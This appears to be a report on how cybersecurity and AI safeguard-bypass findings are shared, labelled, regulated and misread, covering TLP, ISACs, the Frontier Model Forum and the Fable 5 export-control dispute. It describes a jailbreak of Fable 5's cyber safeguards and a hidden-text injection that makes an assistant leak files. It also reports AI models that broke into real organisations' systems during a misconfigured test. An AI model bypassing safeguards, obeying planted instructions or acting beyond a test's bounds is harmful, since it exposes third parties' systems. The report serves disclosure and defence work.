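FS-ISAC leaves senders' names out of the alerts it makes from members' submissions. Its CERES Forum, a separate group for central banks and regulators, promises senders anonymity and checks that submissions come from real subscribers. Recipients can therefore trust that a genuine institution sent a submission without knowing which one.

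Recipients can't judge a source's track record if they don't know who the source is. In the first version of CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, for example, CISA replaced every anonymous sender's name with "DHS NCCIC", the name of a government cyber centre, so recipients couldn't tell careful anonymous contributors from careless ones. FS-ISAC partly addresses this problem by adding automated confidence scores to the intelligence in its sharing application.

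### The Traffic Light Protocol

Once the bank has chosen a recipient, it has to say how widely the recipient may share the information. Most security teams use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a set of colour labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022 and defines four labels, one of which has a stricter form.

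| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people the source gave it to |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

In these rules, "clients" are people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, so a bank's ordinary customers don't count. "Community" means everyone in cyber defence unless the source defines it more narrowly, so GREEN allows much wider sharing than the word suggests. Health-ISAC uses a narrower definition, allowing members to pass GREEN information only to peers and partners within its own trust community.

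Only the source can relax a label. A recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask first. The Calread finding might go through these stages:

| Date | What the bank shares | Label | Who may now have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Full report | TLP:RED | The maintainer |
| 8 March | Full report | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Also staff who need it at the two companies that ship Calread |
| 20 March | "Turn off automatic reading of invitations in these programs" | TLP:AMBER | FS-ISAC members, and clients of theirs who need it |
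| 30 March | The same warning, with the date of the patch | TLP:GREEN | Defenders in every sector |
| 2 April | Description of the flaw, with the patch | TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

On 4 March the maintainer can't tell the two companies without the bank's permission. The bank gives permission on 8 March by relaxing the label, which also lets each company's engineers discuss the report with colleagues. The warnings of 20 and 30 March would break the embargo unless everyone bound by it agreed to them. The exploit can stay at AMBER+STRICT after 2 April because each label applies to a particular document or message, so the bank can label the exploit separately.

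The AMBER label causes problems for organisations that buy in their security. A contractor that receives an AMBER warning may pass it to the clinics it protects, because they are its clients. But a clinic that receives the same warning needs the source's permission to pass it to the contractor, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022). The clinic might have nobody else who can act on it. The clinic also needs permission to forward the warning to the supplier of the affected equipment. The guide's simple remedy is for the source to add a line allowing recipients to share the information with anyone who provides them with cyber services. A bank writing to small organisations should probably add that line every time.

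An organisation can also protect others without showing them the information. For example, a parent company that receives a hostile internet address marked AMBER+STRICT can block the address at all its subsidiaries without telling them about the report.

These labels are conventions, and a TLP label in an email's subject line doesn't prevent the reader from forwarding the message. CISA notes that the protocol isn't legally binding and doesn't override legal duties. The labels also don't cover how to store information, so a recipient could leave a RED report on an unencrypted laptop and still comply. An ISAC can make the labels enforceable by writing them into its membership agreement, as Health-ISAC does. The bank has no such contract with the hospital that emailed, so it would have to rely on the hospital's good faith or ask it to sign an agreement.

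### STIX, TAXII and MISP

Much threat intelligence passes between computers in quantities too large for people to read each label and decide what to do. STIX is a common format for describing this intelligence. If an attacker is sending the false Calread invitations from one internet address, a STIX record can hold the address, the date from which it was hostile, a link to the malware involved and a marking such as TLP:AMBER.

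TAXII is the system for delivering STIX records. An ISAC puts the records in a collection on its server, and each member's software regularly checks for new ones. Members of IT-ISAC, the technology sector's centre, can use STIX and TAXII to get indicators from the US Department of Homeland Security as well as from one another.

MISP is a free, open-source program that many security teams use to store, compare and exchange intelligence. It gives each record a distribution setting, such as "this community only" or "connected communities". When a record marked for connected communities reaches another organisation's server, MISP narrows the setting to that server's own community so that the record doesn't keep spreading.

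The distribution settings restrict sharing more than a label in an email can, but only among programs that follow the same rules. FIRST lets the designers of each exchange decide how their software should treat TLP labels. An analyst can still copy an address from a restricted record into a public post.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

A jailbreak doesn't fit these systems well. It may be a conversation that works four times in ten on one version of a model, and the people who most need to know about it are other AI developers. Anthropic argued in an undated statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that developers need a way to tell one another about serious risks in their models and how to remedy them.

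The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that the largest US developers support. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most capable AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model, with the indicators they leave;
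- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping to make biological weapons.

In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that the sharing mechanism was in place. Meserole (2026) named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The members seem to use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum provides a confidential channel and legal arrangements that protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It has also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

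The members may also share intelligence for commercial reasons. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the output. All three lose money from this copying, so each gains directly from helping the others detect it. A company gains much less from warning a rival about a jailbreak that works only on the rival's model.

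Outsiders can't tell how well the agreement works. The Forum doesn't say how many reports members have exchanged, how long they took or whether anyone fixed a model as a result. The full text isn't public either, so it's unclear whether or how the Forum would enforce the agreement, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. A hospital or a small AI company receives nothing directly. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers, and might build channels to governments as needed. Its information-sharing page lists no progress report since then, only a general policy brief from May.

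### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share intelligence about AI security threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned this work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

Seven months later the centre was still under discussion. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. Nobody has announced who could join or whether it would handle jailbreaks, so a developer can't yet plan on using it.

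The government moved faster on software flaws. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. It was already receiving reports when the White House (2026) announced it in July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with AI developers and operators of essential services. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws found with AI, removes duplicates and tells vendors about the rest through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used. It also aims to stop several organisations from scanning the same software.

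For a partner with hundreds of findings, one recipient that removes duplicates and knows the vendors could save a lot of work, but the partner has to trust that recipient with every finding. In July, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement didn't explain how companies would join, what sharing rules would apply or how the government would protect sensitive findings. It also warned that bank supervisors might eventually build Gold Eagle's output into what they expect of banks, which could make a cautious bank less willing to contribute.

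CISA's role in AI policy has also become less certain. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that public discussions of a newer White House task force had left CISA out, and that experts thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. On 12 November the task force discussed ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

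### The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Before a company sends an urgent warning, its lawyer will ask whether doing so could lead to a lawsuit. In the United States, the answer usually depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the government and one another. The Act is often called CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA. Its definition of "indicator" covers technical traces as well as information needed to describe a security vulnerability. A defensive measure might be a filter that blocks the false Calread invitations.

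Companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from lawsuits over sharing information. Competitors can exchange this information without breaking antitrust law, though agreements on matters such as prices aren't protected. Information that companies give the government is exempt from freedom of information requests, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege.

In return, a company must check each indicator before sharing it and remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It can use software to do this. For example, a report of a phishing attack could include the attacker's email address, but would usually have to leave out the names of the employees who received the message.

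The Act creates no duty to share or to warn anyone. It also does not override private contracts, so it would not have released a Glasswing partner from the original confidentiality clauses.

For more than a year, companies haven't been able to count on these protections. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025 for about six weeks. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). A law signed on 3 February renewed it until September and backdated the renewal to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The backdating covered companies that had shared information during the gaps, but their lawyers couldn't have known at the time that it would.

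The current stopgap is due to end on 11 December, and on 8 December the House introduced another spending bill that would extend the Act again, Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul will give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year, so a longer renewal may become easier.

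The government has revived a council in which infrastructure companies and officials discuss threats, but the new charter omits the liability protection that participants used to have. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, its security chief, Errol Weiss, warns that companies relied on that protection to speak openly.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

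Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

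The duty to report is narrow. A bank that finds a flaw in Calread doesn't have to report it, because the bank doesn't make the software. A volunteer who earns nothing from Calread doesn't have to report it either. A company that sells an email program containing Calread has to report the flaw only once it learns that somebody is exploiting it. As far as anyone can tell, most of the flaws that AI models find are unknown to attackers, so they don't trigger the duty. When the duty does apply, a TLP label on the original report doesn't remove it.

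From December 2027, the Act as adopted in 2024 will also require manufacturers that find a flaw in a component to report it to whoever maintains the component, even if nobody is exploiting the flaw. If they have written a fix, they must share that too. This would make some of the sharing that Glasswing partners now do by choice a legal duty for companies that sell software in Europe.

### Do these laws cover a jailbreak?

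Both laws suit ordinary software flaws better than weaknesses in AI models. The US Act covers threats to the security of computers and the information on them, and it excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms of use. The European Act covers products, including the remote computing a product needs to work. It may therefore apply to the model behind a developer's phone app but not to a chatbot that people reach only through a website.

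The table applies the laws to some examples. The answers for model weaknesses are interpretations of the statutes' wording, and a court could disagree.

| Weakness | Does the US Act protect sharing? | Must an EU manufacturer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calread flaw that nobody has exploited | Yes | No |
| Calread flaw that attackers are exploiting | Yes | Yes, if its product contains the flaw |
| Hidden text on a web page that makes an AI assistant send out a user's files | Probably | Probably, if the assistant counts as a product and attackers are using the trick |
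| Jailbreak that makes a model write malware | Unclear | Unclear, even if attackers are using it |
| Jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus | Probably not | Probably not |

Of the three model weaknesses, the assistant that leaks files fits the US Act most easily, because the trick steals information from a computer. The malware jailbreak is harder to fit because, although it defeats a safeguard that protects other people's computers, the user may have done nothing to the developer's system except type a forbidden request. In the virus example the danger is to people's health, which a law about computer security was not written to cover.

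The Frontier Model Forum agreement covers all three, but a contract between developers can't give them immunity from lawsuits by third parties. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. Congress could provide some of these by adding weaknesses in AI models to the 2015 Act's definitions, although the February renewal changed only the expiry date.

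## How recipients misread shared findings

Even the right recipient of an accurate finding can think it proves more than it does. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline for nearly three weeks amid a dispute over whether US officials had made this mistake.

### From a possible flaw to a working attack

Suppose the bank's engineer warns the hospital that the Calread flaw could let an attacker run commands. Whatever the engineer meant, a hurried reader can take "could" to mean any of four things: Calread mishandles a false title length, an invitation from a stranger can reach the faulty code, somebody has written an invitation that runs commands, or attackers are already sending such invitations. Each claim is more alarming than the one before and needs its own evidence.

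A recent flaw in OpenJDK, free software that runs programs written in Java, shows how recipients could misread a warning. Its nickname, Java4Shell, recalls Log4Shell, a notorious Java flaw from 2021. *Critical Java vulnerability could help hackers compromise many popular applications* (Geller, 2026) reports that the effects could be widespread but that researchers don't expect attacks to be easy. *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (Zorz, 2026) reports that an attack is tricky and works only with specific processors. A hospital that reads only about the widespread effects might postpone other urgent repairs without checking which processors its servers have.

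Recipients can also make the opposite mistake and treat a difficult attack as impossible. An attack that is difficult in November may be easy by January, especially now that AI models can write exploits. Senders who describe an attack as difficult should therefore date that assessment and explain what makes the attack hard.

### Why most alarms can be false

Recipients can also mistake a match with a shared indicator for proof that a computer was compromised. A match, such as a connection to a listed internet address, shows only that the computer did something an attacker's victims also did. Uncompromised computers may do the same thing, and there are usually far more of them.

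Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines and attackers have compromised 10 of them. A detection rule catches 99% of compromised machines and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy ones. It will flag 9.9 of the 10 compromised machines on average, and 99.9 of the 9,990 healthy ones. The chance that a flagged machine is really compromised is:

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

So about ten of every eleven alarms are false, although the rule sounds 99% accurate. People who forget how rare compromised machines are make a base-rate error. The table shows the effect of changing one factor.

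| Change | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| The rule catches every compromised machine | 10 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Only 0.1% of healthy machines raise an alarm | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Attackers have compromised 100 machines | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| A second, independent check with the same accuracy | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

Recipients can trust a match much more if the search raises fewer false alarms, but only slightly more if it catches more compromised machines. A second check helps most, provided it looks at different evidence, because searching for the same address again would flag the same healthy machines.

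Sharing an indicator widely makes the problem worse, because most recipients have not been attacked. If 200 hospitals with 10,000 machines each use the rule, and attackers have compromised 10 machines at one hospital, they will get about 20,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. At the other 199 hospitals, every alarm will be false. The indicator may still be worth sharing, since it could help the compromised hospital find its attackers. But the sender should tell recipients what a match means and what to check next.

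### The Burlington Electric alarm

The Burlington Electric Department, a small electricity company in Vermont, had this problem in 2016. On the night of 29 December, the US Department of Homeland Security warned utilities about malicious code linked to Grizzly Steppe, its name for a Russian hacking campaign. The company scanned its computers, found suspicious internet traffic on one that was not connected to the grid, isolated it and told federal officials (Burlington Electric Department, 2016).

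The next day, The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. T&D World explains that an employee had in fact been checking a Yahoo email account when the laptop connected to an internet address on the government's list. On 31 December the utility said that, according to federal officials, the same kind of traffic had appeared elsewhere in the country. Fortune (2017) reports that investigators later found a common malware program called Neutrino on the laptop, but that it was probably unrelated to the Russian campaign.

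The utility was right to report the match. But in its first public statement, which Rappler quotes, it said it had "detected the malware" on a laptop, while the version on its website mentions only suspicious traffic. Somebody in government had also given the newspaper an incomplete account before investigators had finished. Fortune could not establish whether the officials, the reporters, or both were wrong.

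The Post later acknowledged its mistake. Calling one or two other utilities before anybody mentioned Russia could have revealed that the traffic was common.

### The Amazon report and the Fable 5 export controls

The Fable 5 dispute had larger consequences, and people still disagree about whether anyone misread anything. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic relied on the model's safeguards to block dangerous cyber work.

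Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result in general terms. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter. The officials suggested he raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, stressing that other developers' models were also a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and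 the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details.

Late that afternoon, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which Herrera and Nolan describe as the government's first explicit limit on the release of a leading AI model. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

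The shutdown also affected defenders. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testers lost access to Mythos. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Did officials misread Amazon's report?

The government argues that the bypass was serious and that Anthropic wouldn't deal with it. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote on 13 June that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned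 Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks thought it hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything other than serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and dismissed the problem as isolated.

Anthropic had helped to create this alarm by saying publicly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, then releasing one with safeguards. An official who heard that someone had defeated those safeguards could reasonably fear that the public now had access to Mythos.

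Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow, meaning that it opened up only a specific kind of harmful work rather than the wide range a universal bypass would. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so getting past them doesn't necessarily produce anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, called the affair a misunderstanding and complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

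After further testing, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an exploit, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic's statement on 12 June had described only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and had not mentioned the exploit code.

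Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, went further than Anthropic. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with her and, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had got help with ordinary defensive work and that this was not a bypass at all. She also thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders.

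About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They described Mythos models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Most of the signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about the bypass.

The published evidence suggests that officials probably mistook a narrow result for a general one. If several weaker models can do what the researchers got Fable 5 to do, then the researchers had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. But that comparison doesn't show what else the same method could have reached. According to Moussouris, the researchers used flaws that were already public and others they had planted. Such flaws are good for testing whether a safeguard holds, but they can't show whether the model would have found flaws that no other model can. Anthropic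 says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its public account describes no test on harder flaws.

The dispute's outcome also fits the narrow reading. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and prompt notice of significant bypasses, so the classifier alone may not have been enough. With the classifier, Fable 5 now blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which is partly what Moussouris predicted. After the relaunch, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

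It is also possible that officials understood Amazon's report and had other reasons to act, in which case the report may have prompted the decision without being its main cause. Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this when discussing the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

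The public has had to rely on other people's descriptions of the report, and the fullest come from Anthropic and an expert it chose. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank CNAS four days before the controls ended, still described the severity of the bypass as contested.

### A scale for safeguard bypasses

Part of the problem was that Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe the severity of a bypass. Software flaws have CVSS scores, which people dispute, but within a fixed framework. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the publication of a draft on 3 July, and Anthropic still labelled it an early draft in late November.

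The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The person grading a bypass scores it on four measures.

| Measure | What it asks | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other models or ordinary scanners can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
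| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How hard is it to turn the bypass into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

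The four scores add up to a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Graders cannot lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick remedy or the bypass has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

The capability gain from a bypass depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that leads a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, this would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass would be rated CJS-0.

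An invented case shows how the scale works. A developer's model is supposed to refuse to look for serious flaws in hospital equipment. On Monday, a tester reports a bypass after trying it on one well-known flaw that several other models can also find. On Thursday, an outside laboratory tries the bypass on ten unfamiliar programs. In six of them, the model finds serious flaws that no other available model can find, usually by the second attempt. A week later, somebody posts the bypass online.

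| Measure | Monday | Thursday | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | High | High |
| Breadth | Not needed | High | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | High | High |
| Discoverability | Not needed | Zero | Full marks |
| Result | CJS-0 | Much more serious | More serious again, unless already CJS-4 |

Monday's score was right for what the tester had found, but it didn't show that the bypass was harmless. Unless the grader also reports what the tester tried, a low score can mislead people just as a frightening headline can.

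If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0. The government described the bypass as a way to reach abilities that only Mythos has, which implies a much higher score. The two sides might still have disagreed if they had used the scale, but it would have focused their disagreement on whether other models can do the same things, which can be tested. Anthropic had made a first comparison by the evening of 12 June, so a neutral laboratory might have made one within days.

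However, the scale measures each bypass against whatever else is available, so scores will fall as other models improve, even if attackers are becoming more dangerous overall. A developer could truthfully rate every new bypass as minor while safeguards across the industry got worse.

Another difficulty is who grades the bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but point out that developers mostly grade bypasses of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have a commercial reason to understate their severity. They want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading. CNAS would give the job to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would reproduce each bypass, test it on other developers' models and then judge its severity. CNAS also proposes measuring depth, meaning whether a bypass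 works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate measure for this.

### The exercise on classified systems

At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The agencies had been running a red-team exercise, in which an organisation simulates an attack on itself to find weaknesses. Warner cited the exercise to argue for compulsory testing of AI models before release. His remark started a story that Mythos had hacked the NSA, which spread while Fable 5 was offline.

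The Economist quoted the remark on 14 June. About a week later, people on social media were sharing it as "NSA confirms a breach", although IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* found no official NSA statement. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach* (2026), added Fable 5 to the story and said the supposed breach had caused the export controls.

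Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* also suggested that the exercise helped to explain the controls. It dated the exercise to 11 June, the day before the controls, but that was the date of Warner's hearing, and Rudd must have briefed Warner before then. The reporter probably confused the two dates.

An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, saying that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that this account also rests on one anonymous source. Neither account describes an intruder,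 though outsiders cannot tell how far Mythos got without the exercise's results.

The Economist's defence editor, Shashank Joshi, admitted it was "a mistake not to have added caveats" to the quotation. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions. The correction may have reached few of the people who saw the original claim. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news, told Straight Arrow that corrections on social media often don't go viral.

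People and AI models can also mistake a real intrusion for a test. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the instructions had described a simulated environment with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model stopped after working out that it had reached a cloud account unconnected with the test.

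Anthropic discovered these incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, some of them months old. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything. An analyst who receives logs marked "simulation" should therefore check where the traffic went before dismissing them.

### Writing a warning that is hard to misread

A confidence statement tells recipients how sure the sender is of each claim, and why. The bank's warning about Calread might read:

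> We are certain that a false title length crashes the current version, because two engineers reproduced it separately. We think there is about a 70% chance that an attacker could use it to run commands, but nobody here has done so. We have found no attacks in our own mail logs and have not looked anywhere else.

The percentage helps because one reader might take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. From the reasons, readers can tell what new evidence would change the answer. If another bank finds a false invitation in its logs, everyone can see which sentence is out of date.

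A warning also needs enough context to be understood correctly when it is passed on. "Mythos found flaws in our network during an authorised test" is harder to mistake for a breach than "Mythos broke into our network", even if somebody quotes it alone. The qualification belongs in the same sentence as the claim, because people drop footnotes when they forward things. Removing details to protect a victim can also remove needed context, so the sender should reread the shortened version as someone unfamiliar with the incident would.

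The most useful context to share with an indicator is how often uncompromised machines match it. The sender can estimate this by searching its own logs from before the attack. If an address appears there every day, recipients need to know that a match alone is weak evidence of compromise.

Independent reproduction works best if both sides accept the tester. Anthropic's choice of Moussouris seems to have made matters worse with the White House. Kahn (2026) relays a report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". That doesn't affect the technical analysis, but a reviewer whom one side distrusts can't settle a dispute. Developers and governments could agree on a laboratory, and give it permission to handle dangerous material, before a dispute arises.

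A partner that finds a bypass should normally contact the developer before the government, because the developer can correct mistakes, compare the result with other models and start on a fix. Amazon apparently did contact Anthropic first, so this step alone is not enough. Officials also needed Anthropic's written reply alongside Amazon's report, and Anthropic needed to know exactly which evidence had alarmed the officials. If the danger is urgent, the partner can contact both at once and say that the developer hasn't yet responded.

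This depends on the developer having somebody who reads such reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic now runs a channel where anyone can report cyber bypasses of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and people who use it may also tell other affected developers. Anthropic's programme for bypasses involving chemical and biological weapons is still open only to people it has accepted.

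## Disclosure deadlines, leaks and use by adversaries

Even a clear, accurate warning fails if attackers exploit the flaw before defenders can fix it. Before a patch exists, attackers can learn of the flaw from someone who knows about it or find it themselves. Once the patch is public, they can study it to identify the flaw, then attack systems that have not yet installed it.

For Calread, the first period ran from 1 March, when the bank found the flaw, to 2 April, when the volunteer published the patch. The second lasted until each user had updated, which the hospital did some time in May. A disclosure deadline pushes the maintainer to shorten the first period, but it doesn't make the hospital update sooner. If the patch is late and the flaw is published at the deadline, attackers learn about it before anyone can repair it.

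### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, sets much shorter deadlines for flaws the company finds in other people's software. The new deadlines apply to reports it sends from the start of 2027.

| | Reports before 1 January 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
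| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Usual wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Each report keeps its original deadline. If Anthropic reports a serious flaw on 31 December, the flaw can stay private until 31 March, but if it sends the report on 1 January, the deadline is 31 January.

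These deadlines are targets that Anthropic can change. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic may also change a deadline when the repair is unusually complex. If a maintainer doesn't answer the first report, Anthropic aims to bring in a coordinator, an organisation that puts those who find flaws in touch with software makers. If that doesn't help, Anthropic publishes the flaw when the deadline expires.

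The policy is unclear about how much Anthropic will publish, and when. In June, VulnCheck pointed out that the version then in force seemed to contradict itself. Anthropic aimed to share "details" after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". The new version has the same two sentences with shorter periods. They are consistent if Anthropic plans to publish an outline first and the rest later. But the wait before publishing full details applies only once there is a patch, so it doesn't limit what Anthropic may reveal about a flaw still unpatched at its deadline.

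If Anthropic had reported the Calread flaw on 4 March under the new limits, the deadline would have been 3 April, one day after the volunteer's patch came out. A week's illness could have made the volunteer miss it, though they might have been given an extension to 17 April. Anthropic could have published full technical details on 2 May, perhaps before the hospital had updated.

### Why give maintainers less time?

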